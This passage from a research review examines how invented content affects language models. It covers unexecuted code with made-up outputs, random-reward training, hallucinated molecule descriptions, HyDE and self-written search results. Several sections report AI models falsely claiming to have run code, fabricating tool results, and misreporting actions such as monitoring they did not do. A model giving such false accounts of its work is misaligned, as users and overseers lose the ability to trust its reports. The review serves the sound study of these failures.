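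Writing code may help partly by keeping the model from repeating itself, whatever output follows the program. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating the same text, and answers with code often avoid this. When Shao and colleagues simply rewarded answers that did not repeat themselves, the models' accuracy rose too.

Random rewards also increased the use of code. When a coin flip decided each reward, accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers, and code use climbed from 65.0% to as much as 95.6%. At one point in this training, accuracy had risen from 23.9% to 69.0% on problems where the model had switched from prose to code, and had fallen from 61.2% to 57.8% on those where it used code both before and after. But accuracy had also risen from 45.5% to 93.9% on the few problems where the model stayed with prose, so the gain after switching is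 not good evidence that code helped.

Training on correct answers also increased code use at first, but the model then returned to prose as it got better at solving problems that way. After 150 steps, it answered 78.2% of the problems correctly and wrote code for fewer than half of them. So writing code was useful when the model was undertrained, and became less necessary with better training.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that discourages large changes in a token's probability. With their settings, the limit is a change of 20% of the old probability. A token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the limit applies, but a token at 0.85 can rise freely because its limit would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability. Training on random rewards therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already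 does most, which for this model is writing code. Random rewards brought no reliable gain when clipping was turned off. In the 2026 version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, they make clipping their main explanation and present code reasoning as a case study.

### Why unexecuted code might help

Shao and colleagues suspect that the model saw many solutions with code during pretraining. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, suggests more specifically in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen's developers trained it on near copies of the benchmark's questions with different numbers, using solutions made with the help of real tools.

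If he is right, an unexecuted program could help in two ways. First, writing it makes the model set out a method. In the distance problem, the model named the coordinates, took the two differences and combined them, with one simple operation per line. Second, the program resembles the training examples, in which a real interpreter had produced the number that followed the code, so a model that imitates those examples well will tend to write the number that the interpreter would have printed.

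This would explain why the forced opening hurt models without such practice. Predicting the output accurately is also hard for some much larger models. Lambert reports that on the distance problem, OpenAI's o3 got about eight decimal places right without code, while OLMo 32B made an error in the fourth.

### Separating the program from its output

None of these experiments separates the benefit of writing a program from the benefit of making up its output. The forced opening, the Python reward and the random rewards all gave the model more chances to do both. The 65.0% is the share of answers containing the word "python", and some of those may have no invented output. The forced opening only states a plan, so it isn't a false report.

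An experimenter could cut each trace right after the program and have the model continue, once with its invented output and once with instructions to continue in prose. If accuracy stayed the same, any gain would come from the program rather than the invented output. A third version could keep the number but drop the claim that it came from a run, as in the earlier edit to the distance problem.

The result would probably vary with the question. In the distance problem, the algebra after the output was enough to reach 3√13. In the base-six problem, the model could do the divisions correctly in prose, so the invented 4323 was probably worse than no output.

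Comparing invented outputs with a real interpreter's is a stricter test. An invented output can at best match the real one if the program is correct, but it could be better if the program has a bug, because the model might write the number the program should have printed.

### Whether the model already knew the questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the gains from random rewards come from memorised test questions. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, could often complete the question and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered only 2.0% correctly.

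They then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen before. The model improved steadily when rewarded for correct answers, didn't reliably improve when rewarded at random, and quickly got worse when rewarded for wrong answers. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that most of the gains from misleading rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are more recent than the models' training data.

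Wu and colleagues also found that the base Qwen models started with much lower scores when questions came in the official chat template, the standard formatting for a conversation, because their initial training had not included it. Much of the apparent improvement from later training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it reached without the template. The template may also explain some of the 15-point gain from the Python opening.

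Two later papers dispute the idea that random rewards work only through memorised questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, included reasoning tasks with questions that neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could ever complete when the text was cut off. On one of these tasks, Operation, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised them more, to 82.4% and 76.0%. On tasks that the models rarely solved even with many attempts, random rewards generally had little effect or did harm. The paper concludes that poor rewards can help when a model is already good at a kind of task, whether or not it has seen the test.

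Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which memorisation alone doesn't explain. They reject the clipping explanation too, because they calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything directly, although it makes the model's outputs less varied. They acknowledge contrary results from Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and attributed the reported gains partly to flaws in evaluation.

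Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report more evidence for memorisation in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They tracked perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability per token rises. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. They take this to mean that the model was retrieving stored answers and reasoning less. The pattern did not appear on LiveMathBench or in Llama. They also located the effect in layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen model, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there.

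However, their method of identifying memorised questions is open to doubt. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this could also happen if the model had learned to solve the question or had merely stopped repeating itself. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the dispute open and points out that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

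A program and its invented output could help more if the model remembers a practised method than if it remembers the answer, because writing the program may lead the model to use the method. The base-six conversions with new numbers suggest that the model remembers a method, at least for that problem. But most of the dispute is about what random rewards do in training. A more direct test would use the forced Python opening on problems that the model can't have seen.

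### Training models to predict what a program prints

If an invented output helps only when it is accurate, models should benefit from learning to predict outputs better. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) tested this in programming in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. They ran about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 longer competition programs, and recorded how the variables changed line by line. A second language model turned these records into plain-language explanations, and the researchers discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on the remaining explanations and ordinary examples of reasoning.

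On CruxEval-O, which tests whether a model can predict what a short Python function returns, training on the explanations raised the 3B model's score from 37.5% to 68.0% and the 7B model's from 48.5% to 75.5%. The explanations added less after a second stage of training, which rewarded correct predictions about competition programs, because models trained without them also became good at the task. On programs for one set of competition problems, the 7B model predicted 79.7% of outputs correctly when it had been trained on the explanations and 75.7% when it had not.

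Maimon and colleagues then had models use the predictions to choose between their own programs. A model wrote several solutions to a problem, predicted what each would print on the example tests, and submitted the one whose predicted outputs passed the most tests. This raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 percentage points, and choosing by actually running the programs was only slightly better. Models also did better when they used their predictions to find and fix mistakes in a single program.

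A 7B model trained both to write programs and to predict their outputs still mispredicted the outputs of its own programs 23.5% of the time on one set of problems and 31.6% on another. These predictions are false content but not false action reports, because the model's task was to simulate the program, which did not require claiming to have run it. The gains in programming therefore came without any false claim that the programs had been run.

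## False reports of using tools and checking work

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model. The model had no code interpreter in these tests, but it often told users that it had run code. Human testers and automated agents held more than 1,000 conversations with o3, and the researchers searched the transcripts with Docent, their software for finding patterns in them. In 71 transcripts o3 claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT, and in 352 it invented justifications. The testers were looking for such behaviour, so these counts don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

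Transluce could not see how OpenAI had trained o3, but it offered several hypotheses about the cause of these false reports. The model may hallucinate, it may go along with users who assume it has tools, or it may have had tools in training that it lacked in the tests. Training that rewards only correct answers may also encourage guessing. Pretending to use a code tool may even raise accuracy on some training tasks, as it perhaps does for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OpenAI's software also removes o3's reasoning from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asks how o3 got a number, the model can no longer read that reasoning and may make up an account.

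### Reports before and after the answer

If o3 gives a number and then claims to have run a program, the claim cannot affect that number, just as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 cannot affect the answer it had already given. The claim can still influence the rest of the conversation because it stays in the model's input.

A claim could change the answer that follows it, whether the claim appears in the trace or in a visible reply such as "I ran the numbers, and the mean is 17". But a reasoning model may already have reached 17 in its hidden trace, in which case the claim in the reply would have little effect on the answer.

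### Invented tool results in newer tests

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents, mostly older models such as GPT-4o, that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces. Much of this happened because the software around the models let them write a tool request and a final answer in one response, then accepted the answer without running the tool.

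The simulated weather came from a random number generator, so a model could not work out the temperature by itself. An invented reading was therefore almost useless, unlike some invented outputs in mathematics.

Invented results can look useful if nobody checks them properly. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 traces with crude text matching, but 5.6% on the same traces when Gurram checked the tools, their settings and the reported values. Human graders, who saw only a description of each task, also accepted plausible results from agents that had run nothing.

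Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what Gemini 2.5 Flash does when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. They asked for values that only the tool could supply, such as a fictional customer's bank balance. In 14.10% of 688 replies, the model gave a value the tool had not supplied, repeated unusable data as if it were the value, or, very rarely, invented a reason for not answering. None of these happened when the tool reported an error, but one of them happened in 45.3% of replies when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

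An added instruction to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering reduced the overall rate to 0.87%. Ninety-two replies improved and one got worse. The report seems to have changed the answer that followed, and it was nearly always true. But the instruction also told the model that failure was an acceptable outcome, which Sethi and colleagues consider the important part. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving the same instruction but having the model write the report after its answer.

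For more recent models, the evidence is mostly individual cases. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, lists two cases in which Claude falsely reported its actions. It said it was monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't, and that it had checked which model was associated with a transcript when it hadn't. Anthropic also tests whether its models claim to have tools they were not given, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

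### Training for reasoning and invented tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, asked whether training a model to reason makes it invent tools more often. They chose 296 tools and wrote questions that each required a particular one, then took that tool away. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged each response. Inventing a tool or trying to use the irrelevant one counted as a hallucination.

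| Model | Version | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to use tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Ordinary | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 96.3% | 100% |
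| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Both rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on GSM8K, which involves no tools, so the increase can't have come from training on tool-use examples. They suggest that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content.

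They attribute most of the jump to 90.2% to the reasoning step, because the version trained without it reached only 41.4%. But that version also improved much less on the training task, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the score of the version that reasoned first rose to 0.45. Some of the difference in invented tools may therefore come from how thoroughly each model had learned to use tools. Some other differences are small. For Qwen3-8B with no tool, 4.1% and 5.4% are about 12 and 16 responses out of 296.

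Telling the trained model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool-use task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable. The status line in Sethi and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is, although it dealt with a different failure in a different model.

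The questions in *The Reasoning Trap* can't be answered without a tool the model lacks, so an invented result could be right only by luck. The study measures how often models invent tools, but it can't show whether doing so ever improves their answers.

### Announcing a check

Some statements a model makes about its actions can become true because it made them. When a model writes "Let me recheck", it hasn't checked anything yet, but the most likely continuation is a check. Suppose a model has given the mean of 11, 14, 18, 20 and 22 as 18. After "Let me recheck", it may write that the numbers add up to 85 and that 85 / 5 = 17. The announcement corrects the answer only by leading to this later text, so the probability of "17" might barely change immediately after the announcement.

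In November 2025, a blogger called martianlantern tried something similar in *Self Doubt Interventions on Chain-of-Thought*, with three small reasoning models that had learned from DeepSeek's R1. The models solved GSM8K problems in numbered steps. The blogger then inserted "Wait! I seem to have made a mistake." at various points in the traces and let the models continue.

| Model size | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it | Best position |
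|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 58–59% | about 70% | End, with early insertion also good |
| 7 billion | mid-70s | high 70s | Not the end, where gains dipped slightly |
| 14 billion | low 80s | high 80s | End |

The post also describes the smallest model's gain as 15–18%, which doesn't match the rise of about 11 or 12 points implied by the post's accuracy figures. By either figure, the smallest model gained most. Traces grew longer after the insertion, especially when it came near the end, which is consistent with the models going back over their steps. The largest model's reported confidence fell slightly, even though its accuracy rose.

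The inserted sentence was often false. The 14B model already got more than four in five problems right, so in most cases there was probably no mistake that affected the answer. A false statement may therefore have raised accuracy by prompting a real check. But this is one person's blog study, and it only compared inserting the sentence with inserting nothing. A neutral sentence that also made the model write more might have worked as well.

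*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supports the general idea with a more systematic test of whether models correct errors in their own output. Adding only the word "Wait" raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 11.7% to 86.8% with its reasoning mode off, compared with 84.3% with reasoning on. For DeepSeek-V3, "Wait" raised accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek's R1. The models could evidently correct many errors that they left uncorrected without the prompt.

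"Wait" is neither true nor false, so the blogger's false claim of a mistake may have been unnecessary. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a blind spot in which models reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but leave the same error uncorrected in their own text. It proposes that an error persists when its influence does not shrink as the model processes more text, and that a word such as "Wait" must be strong enough to interrupt this.

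### Claiming that a check has taken place

"I have rechecked, and the mean is 18" presents the check as finished, so the natural continuation is the final answer. It also repeats the wrong number. A model that would have recalculated after "Let me recheck" may instead go straight to 18.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a sentence as a check only if it tests, or begins to test, something the model has already stated, for example by recalculating it. It excludes "Let me think again", which may lead to a check but doesn't begin one.

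It is harder to prove that a model didn't recheck its work than that it didn't run Python, because it might redo a small sum internally without writing it down. It is easier to measure how much a written step affects the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, 90.1% of 1,704 steps written after the model had committed to an answer changed that answer's probability by less than 0.001.

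Even a real check may fail to affect the answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether a proposed solution to a logic puzzle satisfied all the rules. In separate conversations, they gave the models the puzzle to solve along with the same proposed solution. Models that had correctly rejected a solution in the first task still used it in the second 93–100% of the time. They could not see their earlier verdicts, but their ability to spot the error was not enough to stop them from using the solution.

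Training can make a model's checks more useful. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions, then had them continue from partly corrupted reasoning. These models recovered more often than both the original models and models trained only to produce solutions. The paper interprets this as a sign that they checked where errors were likely and did less "fake" verification.

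### Separating the claim from the value

An experimenter could isolate the effect of a false action report by extending the earlier edit to the distance problem. They would put the same value into a trace as "I ran this and got 17", "I estimate 17", or just "17", and compare the probability of the correct answer after each. They would then do the same with a wrong value such as 18.

A simple model shows what to expect. Say the claim raises the chance that the model adopts the stated value from u₀ to u₁. The stated value is right with probability c, and the model's answer is right with probability g when it does not adopt the value. If these chances are independent of whether the model adopts the value,

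change in accuracy = (u₁ − u₀)(c − g)

A claim that makes a number more convincing helps only if the number is more reliable than the answer the model would otherwise give. If invented outputs are right 80% of the time and the model's other answers 50%, a claim that makes the model use the invented outputs 20 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 6 points. If the percentages are reversed, the claim lowers accuracy by 6 points.

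Nobody appears to have published this three-way test inside a model's own trace. Kawada and Kellis come closest. They gave nine models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, along with a wrong answer in the user's message. All nine adopted the wrong answer more often when it followed "my calculator showed" than when it followed "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. The models adopted wrong answers even more often when they came in a message from a tool.

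The log-probabilities help explain why. Before offering a wrong value, Kawada and Kellis measured how strongly each model preferred it to the correct answer, or the reverse. They estimated that 30–85% of that preference remained, depending on the model, when the value came from a user, but only 0–44% when it came from a tool. A model that knew the right answer thus gave its own knowledge less weight when a tool appeared to contradict it than when a user did.

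Wrong values still helped sometimes. On problems the models almost never solved alone, a wrong value close to the right one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they usually solved, similar values lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%. Copying the wrong value would have produced a wrong answer, so the gain on hard problems must have come from using the value as a clue. The formula above doesn't account for this effect.

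*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a related test in which Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item or decline to answer. Some conversations contained a wrong code, either in a tool result or in an earlier statement that Bronder had written and attributed to the model. Claude gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials with the tool result and in none of 22 with the earlier statement. In a repeat of the test, it did so in 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. When the code was correct, Claude answered correctly in 11 of 12 trials with the tool result and in none with the earlier statement. As the formula predicts, the tool result, which was the more convincing source, helped when its code was correct and did harm when it was wrong.

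The advantage disappeared when Bronder announced both records in advance and put the competing text in the same message as the tool result. Claude then adopted the wrong code from ordinary text in all 60 trials and from the tool result in 57. In the first experiment, Bronder had told Claude to retrieve a record, and Claude's own earlier statement did not look like one. Claude may have adopted a code because the text looked like the record it had to consult, rather than because a tool had produced it. Claude still adopted 15 of 24 wrong codes when the tool result was marked as unchecked.

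Research on hints suggests that a hint's effect depends on both the value it gives and its supposed source. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) put 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "Wikipedia says it's" into prompts. Citing a source improved accuracy, while expressing certainty reduced it by 7% compared with expressing uncertainty. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), four models adopted a wrong option more often when the prompt credited it to an expert than to an AI, a majority or a student. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models hints on four-choice questions from sources described as right 25% of the time, no better than chance, and the hinted answers still became more likely.

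These results may not carry over to claims in a model's own trace. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) placed wrong hints in a user's message or the model's own earlier message. Overall, the four models adopted 24.2% of the hints in the user's message and 14.5% of those in their own. But when the wording was identical, one model adopted the user's hints more often, by 7 percentage points, and another adopted its own more often by the same margin, so much of the overall difference may have come from the wording.

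*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning on mathematics problems conflicted with a program's actual output, the model followed its own reasoning more than half the time. If a model can reject a real interpreter's output, it can presumably also reject an output it invented.

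## Invented facts and documents as hints

In Kawada and Kellis's experiment, wrong values close to the right ones helped the models on hard arithmetic problems. Some methods deliberately use invented text in a similar way. A model writes facts, descriptions or whole documents that may be false, and the same model or another one then uses them as input.

### Descriptions of molecules

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, tested whether hallucinations can help language models in drug discovery. They used molecules in SMILES notation, which writes atoms and bonds as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Seven language models described each molecule in words. The researchers then put a description between the SMILES string and a yes-or-no question, and all seven models answered using their own descriptions and each other's.

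The questions came from five datasets and were about whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating (HIV), passes from the blood into the brain (BBBP), failed clinical trials because it was toxic (Clintox), has side effects on the reproductive system or breast (SIDER), or may harm mitochondria (Tox21). The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates a random molecule with the property above a random one without it. Guessing scores 50%.

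Most of the descriptions were unfaithful. An automatic checker compared them with descriptions by MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules, and gave them average consistency scores of 7% to 21%. The table gives average ROC-AUC over the seven models and five datasets.

| Text added to the SMILES string | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | |
| Facts from PubChem, a chemistry database | 58.3 | +7.8 |
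| Description by MolT5 | 50.1 | −0.5 |
| Description by GPT-4o | 54.6 | +4.1 |
| Description by GPT-3.5 | 52.2 | +1.6 |
| Description by ChemLLM-7B | 52.0 | +1.4 |
| Description by Llama-3-8B | 51.4 | +0.8 |
| Description by Ministral-8B | 51.1 | +0.6 |
| Description by Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | −0.3 |
| Description by Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 48.9 | −1.7 |

Among the model-written descriptions, GPT-4o's helped most, adding 4.07 points, but accurate text from PubChem added almost twice as much. The effect depended heavily on which model received the descriptions. Falcon3-Mamba-7B's score rose from 44.1 to 53.7 with GPT-4o's descriptions, 8.2 points higher than with the PubChem text. Llama-3-8B scored 61.2 with no description and lower with every model's descriptions, including its own.

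To see which inventions helped, Yuan and colleagues collected 18,872 cases in which a description led Falcon3-Mamba-7B to the right answer with more confidence than any of the three baselines (no text, MolT5 or PubChem), then used DeepSeek-R1 to label the errors in those descriptions. About 85% were false statements about the molecule's structure, and 12% were invented uses or biological effects. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such errors act as "implicit counterfactuals", hypothetical versions of the molecule that help a model detect relevant patterns.

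### Simpler explanations for the gains

Without descriptions, the models scored close to chance on average, and four of the seven scored below 50, meaning that those four tended to rank the molecules in the wrong order. Adding text that merely disturbs a ranking will tend to move its score towards 50, which raises low scores and lowers high ones. The results largely fit this pattern. Descriptions raised the average score in 21 of 28 pairings of reader and writer when the reader had started below 50, but in only 2 of 21 when it had started above.

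The HIV dataset is by far the largest, with 4,113 test molecules. Scores there ranged from 38 to 68 without descriptions and from 46 to 57 with GPT-4o's, and the average fell by 1.2 points. Disturbance can't explain every result, though, because on Tox21 GPT-4o's descriptions raised the average from 57.3 to 61.2, further from chance.

Some of the descriptions probably contain useful true information. GPT-4o might recognise a known drug and mention what it does, even if it gets the structure wrong. PubChem's text includes the compound's names, which could also help a model recall facts about it. The consistency scores are a poor guide to whether a description contains useful true information, because they measure agreement with MolT5, whose own descriptions did not help on average.

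Most of GPT-4o's gain came from BBBP and Clintox, which are too small for precise comparisons. BBBP has only 33 test molecules without the property, and Clintox has only 11 with it. For a model that guesses, the Clintox score has a standard error of about 9 points. Results also varied between similar experiments. With its own descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.6 in the main experiment, where the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) was 0.6. In a separate experiment, it averaged 57.0 at a temperature of 0.5 and 56.1 at 0.7.

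Longer prompts may have helped too, at least for small models. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, gained 9 to 15 points from every source of text, including MolT5. Yuan and colleagues did not test filler text of equal length or descriptions of the wrong molecule, either of which would have helped separate these explanations.

The finding about structural errors is also weak because it leaves out how often the same errors appeared in descriptions that didn't help. Structural errors may simply be the most common kind. Llama-3-8B's descriptions counted as beneficial for 84% of HIV molecules, where the right answer is "No" 96% of the time, but for only 18% of BBBP molecules, where it is "No" 16% of the time. The descriptions may just have made Falcon3-Mamba-7B more likely to answer "No", whatever the molecule.

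Models can also do well on chemistry tasks by using superficial cues. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that models predict molecular weight almost perfectly from SMILES strings but fail after a simple mathematical change to the target values. This suggests they may rely on a cue such as the number of tokens.

A direct test would correct the false statements in a description, leave the rest unchanged and compare the scores. The same test would work for false claims in a model's own chemical reasoning. The experiment shows that largely unfaithful text can raise some models' scores, but without such a test it doesn't show that the falsehoods are responsible.

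### Background knowledge written by a model

The idea of giving a model text written by a language model dates back to at least 2020, when *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* tested whether generated passages helped BERT, an early language model, answer factual questions. BERT's overall accuracy fell, although the passages helped on 7% of the questions in one dataset. BERT treated every generated passage as a plausible continuation of the question, so it did not ignore the bad ones.

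Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*. GPT-3 wrote up to 20 statements for each question, and a second model answered once with each statement and once with none. The method chose the answer with the highest confidence. On NumerSense, which asks for missing numbers in everyday facts, this raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.0%, while random sentences raised it only to 68.5%. On QASC, a school science test, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.3%, compared with 49.4% for random sentences. The relevance of the statements therefore mattered much more than the extra text.

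Truth also seems to have mattered. Two experts judged statements that had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Of the statements that corrected the answer and that the experts considered helpful, 95% were factual, while 86% of those that misled the model and that the experts considered harmful were not factual. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because experts are unlikely to call a statement helpful if they can see that it is false.

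In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model corrected its answer after being given a false statement. The model had to complete "an easel can have ... or four legs". It scored "two" slightly above "three" at first, but switched to "three" when given "A tripod is a kind of easel." The statement is backwards, since some easels are tripods, but it mentions an object with three legs. The score for "three" rose only from 0.45 to 0.46.

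A reasoning model can also write background facts for itself. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, took facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces, removed statements that gave away the answer, and had the model answer again with only the remaining facts. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it could after reading facts about the earlier kings.

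*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly argues that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings back the memory, even if it isn't a logical argument. So a false claim could in principle work as a reminder, as "Ballarat is a suburb of Melbourne" does in the earlier example.

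However, false facts usually accompanied worse answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to correct answers, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, which has simpler wording, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

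Hard questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would suggest no difference. But sampling noise alone can push such a slope below 1. The plot also compares traces with false facts to traces with true ones, so a false fact could still be better than no fact.

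### Imagined documents that lead to real ones

False text can do less damage if a model uses it only to find something real. The best-known method of this kind is HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, which Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a question and writes a passage that answers it. The passage may contain invented details.
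2. An encoder, a separate model, turns the passage into a vector. This is a list of numbers, and texts about similar things tend to have similar vectors.
3. The software can average the vectors of several such passages and of the question itself.
4. It compares the result with the vectors of real documents and returns the closest ones.

With N imagined passages d₁ to d_N, a question q and an encoder f, the search vector is

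v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

The software ranks the real documents by the inner product of each one's vector with v. An imagined passage helps because it resembles the real documents more than the question does. The encoder therefore only has to measure how similar two documents are, which it can learn without examples of questions paired with relevant documents.

Suppose a model invents a passage that calls Ballarat a suburb of Melbourne. The passage's vector will probably still be close to those of accurate pages about Ballarat. The software discards the invented passage, so the mistake doesn't reach a model that answers from the search results. A worse error, such as placing Ballarat in Ireland, could still do harm because the search might return accurate pages about the wrong country.

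On web searches from a 2019 test collection, HyDE raised the score of the encoder Contriever from 44.5 to 61.3, on a scale that rewards relevant documents near the top of the results. BM25, a standard method based on matching words, scored 50.6. Gao and colleagues expected the encoder to filter out false details because a vector is too small to keep everything in the passage. Their main experiments don't test this directly, since they compare different models rather than true and false passages. The quality of the writing model did matter, because the score was only 48.9 when the much smaller Flan-T5 wrote the passages.

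Some developers explicitly ask for invented details. The HyDE prompt for financial questions in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) instructs the model to include specific numbers before it has seen the documents that contain the real figures. The invented numbers could help if they make the generated passage look more like a financial report.

### Whether the passages are really invented

If the model already knows the answer, its "hypothetical" passage may just repeat it. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three collections of claims to verify. Seven models wrote passages for HyDE and for Query2doc, a related method that adds the passage to a word-based search. The researchers checked whether each passage contained a sentence that followed from the evidence the search was meant to find.

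With GPT-4o-mini and HyDE, 83.5% of the claims in FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, had such a passage. The search found 40.0% of the evidence for these claims and 23.4% for the others, compared with 26.8% for all claims when it used no passage. On SciFact, which is about scientific papers, the search found 68.4%, 50.8% and 55.1% of the evidence, respectively. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the gains may come largely from what the models already know, and that the methods may work less well for new or obscure facts.

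This is good evidence that the most useful passages contained true information, but weaker evidence that the others did harm. The baseline covers all claims, and claims the model knew little about may have been harder to search for anyway. A fair comparison would use the same claims with and without a passage. A passage can also fail to match the evidence without being false.

*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) supports the concern about obscure facts. When a model does not know the subject, it may add made-up things or unrelated terms to the search. When a question has several meanings, it tends to write about the most popular one, so the search misses documents about the others. The method in *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) avoids these problems by having the model judge the relevance of real documents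 instead.

### Search results without a search engine

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, went further and had models write the search results themselves. The model writes a search query, then "results" between markers, and finally an answer, in one continuous text. Like the invented program outputs, these results can be correct, but here the prompt tells the model to write them.

Fan and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers, plus a small reward for following the format. They then tested the models on six sets of factual questions, some of which require combining several facts. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

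| Model | Step-by-step prompt, before training | Self-written results, after training | Up to three results replaced by real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 47.9 |

Training alone accounts for part of the improvement. The two Llama models scored 26.5 and 38.6 when trained to reason without writing search results, so the self-written results added about 9 and 5 points. With them, the larger model scored 43.1, while the best version trained with another method and using Google during the test scored 41.5. Fan and colleagues did not separate true results from false ones, so the gain may come entirely from facts that the models recalled correctly.

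Real results were better for three of the four models. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, may have had trouble using text that differed from what it would have written. Fan and colleagues also tried a version in which the first search was always real, but later ones were real only when the model seemed uncertain. This reduced the number of real searches by 20–42%. Accuracy changed little for three models but fell from 46.8% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

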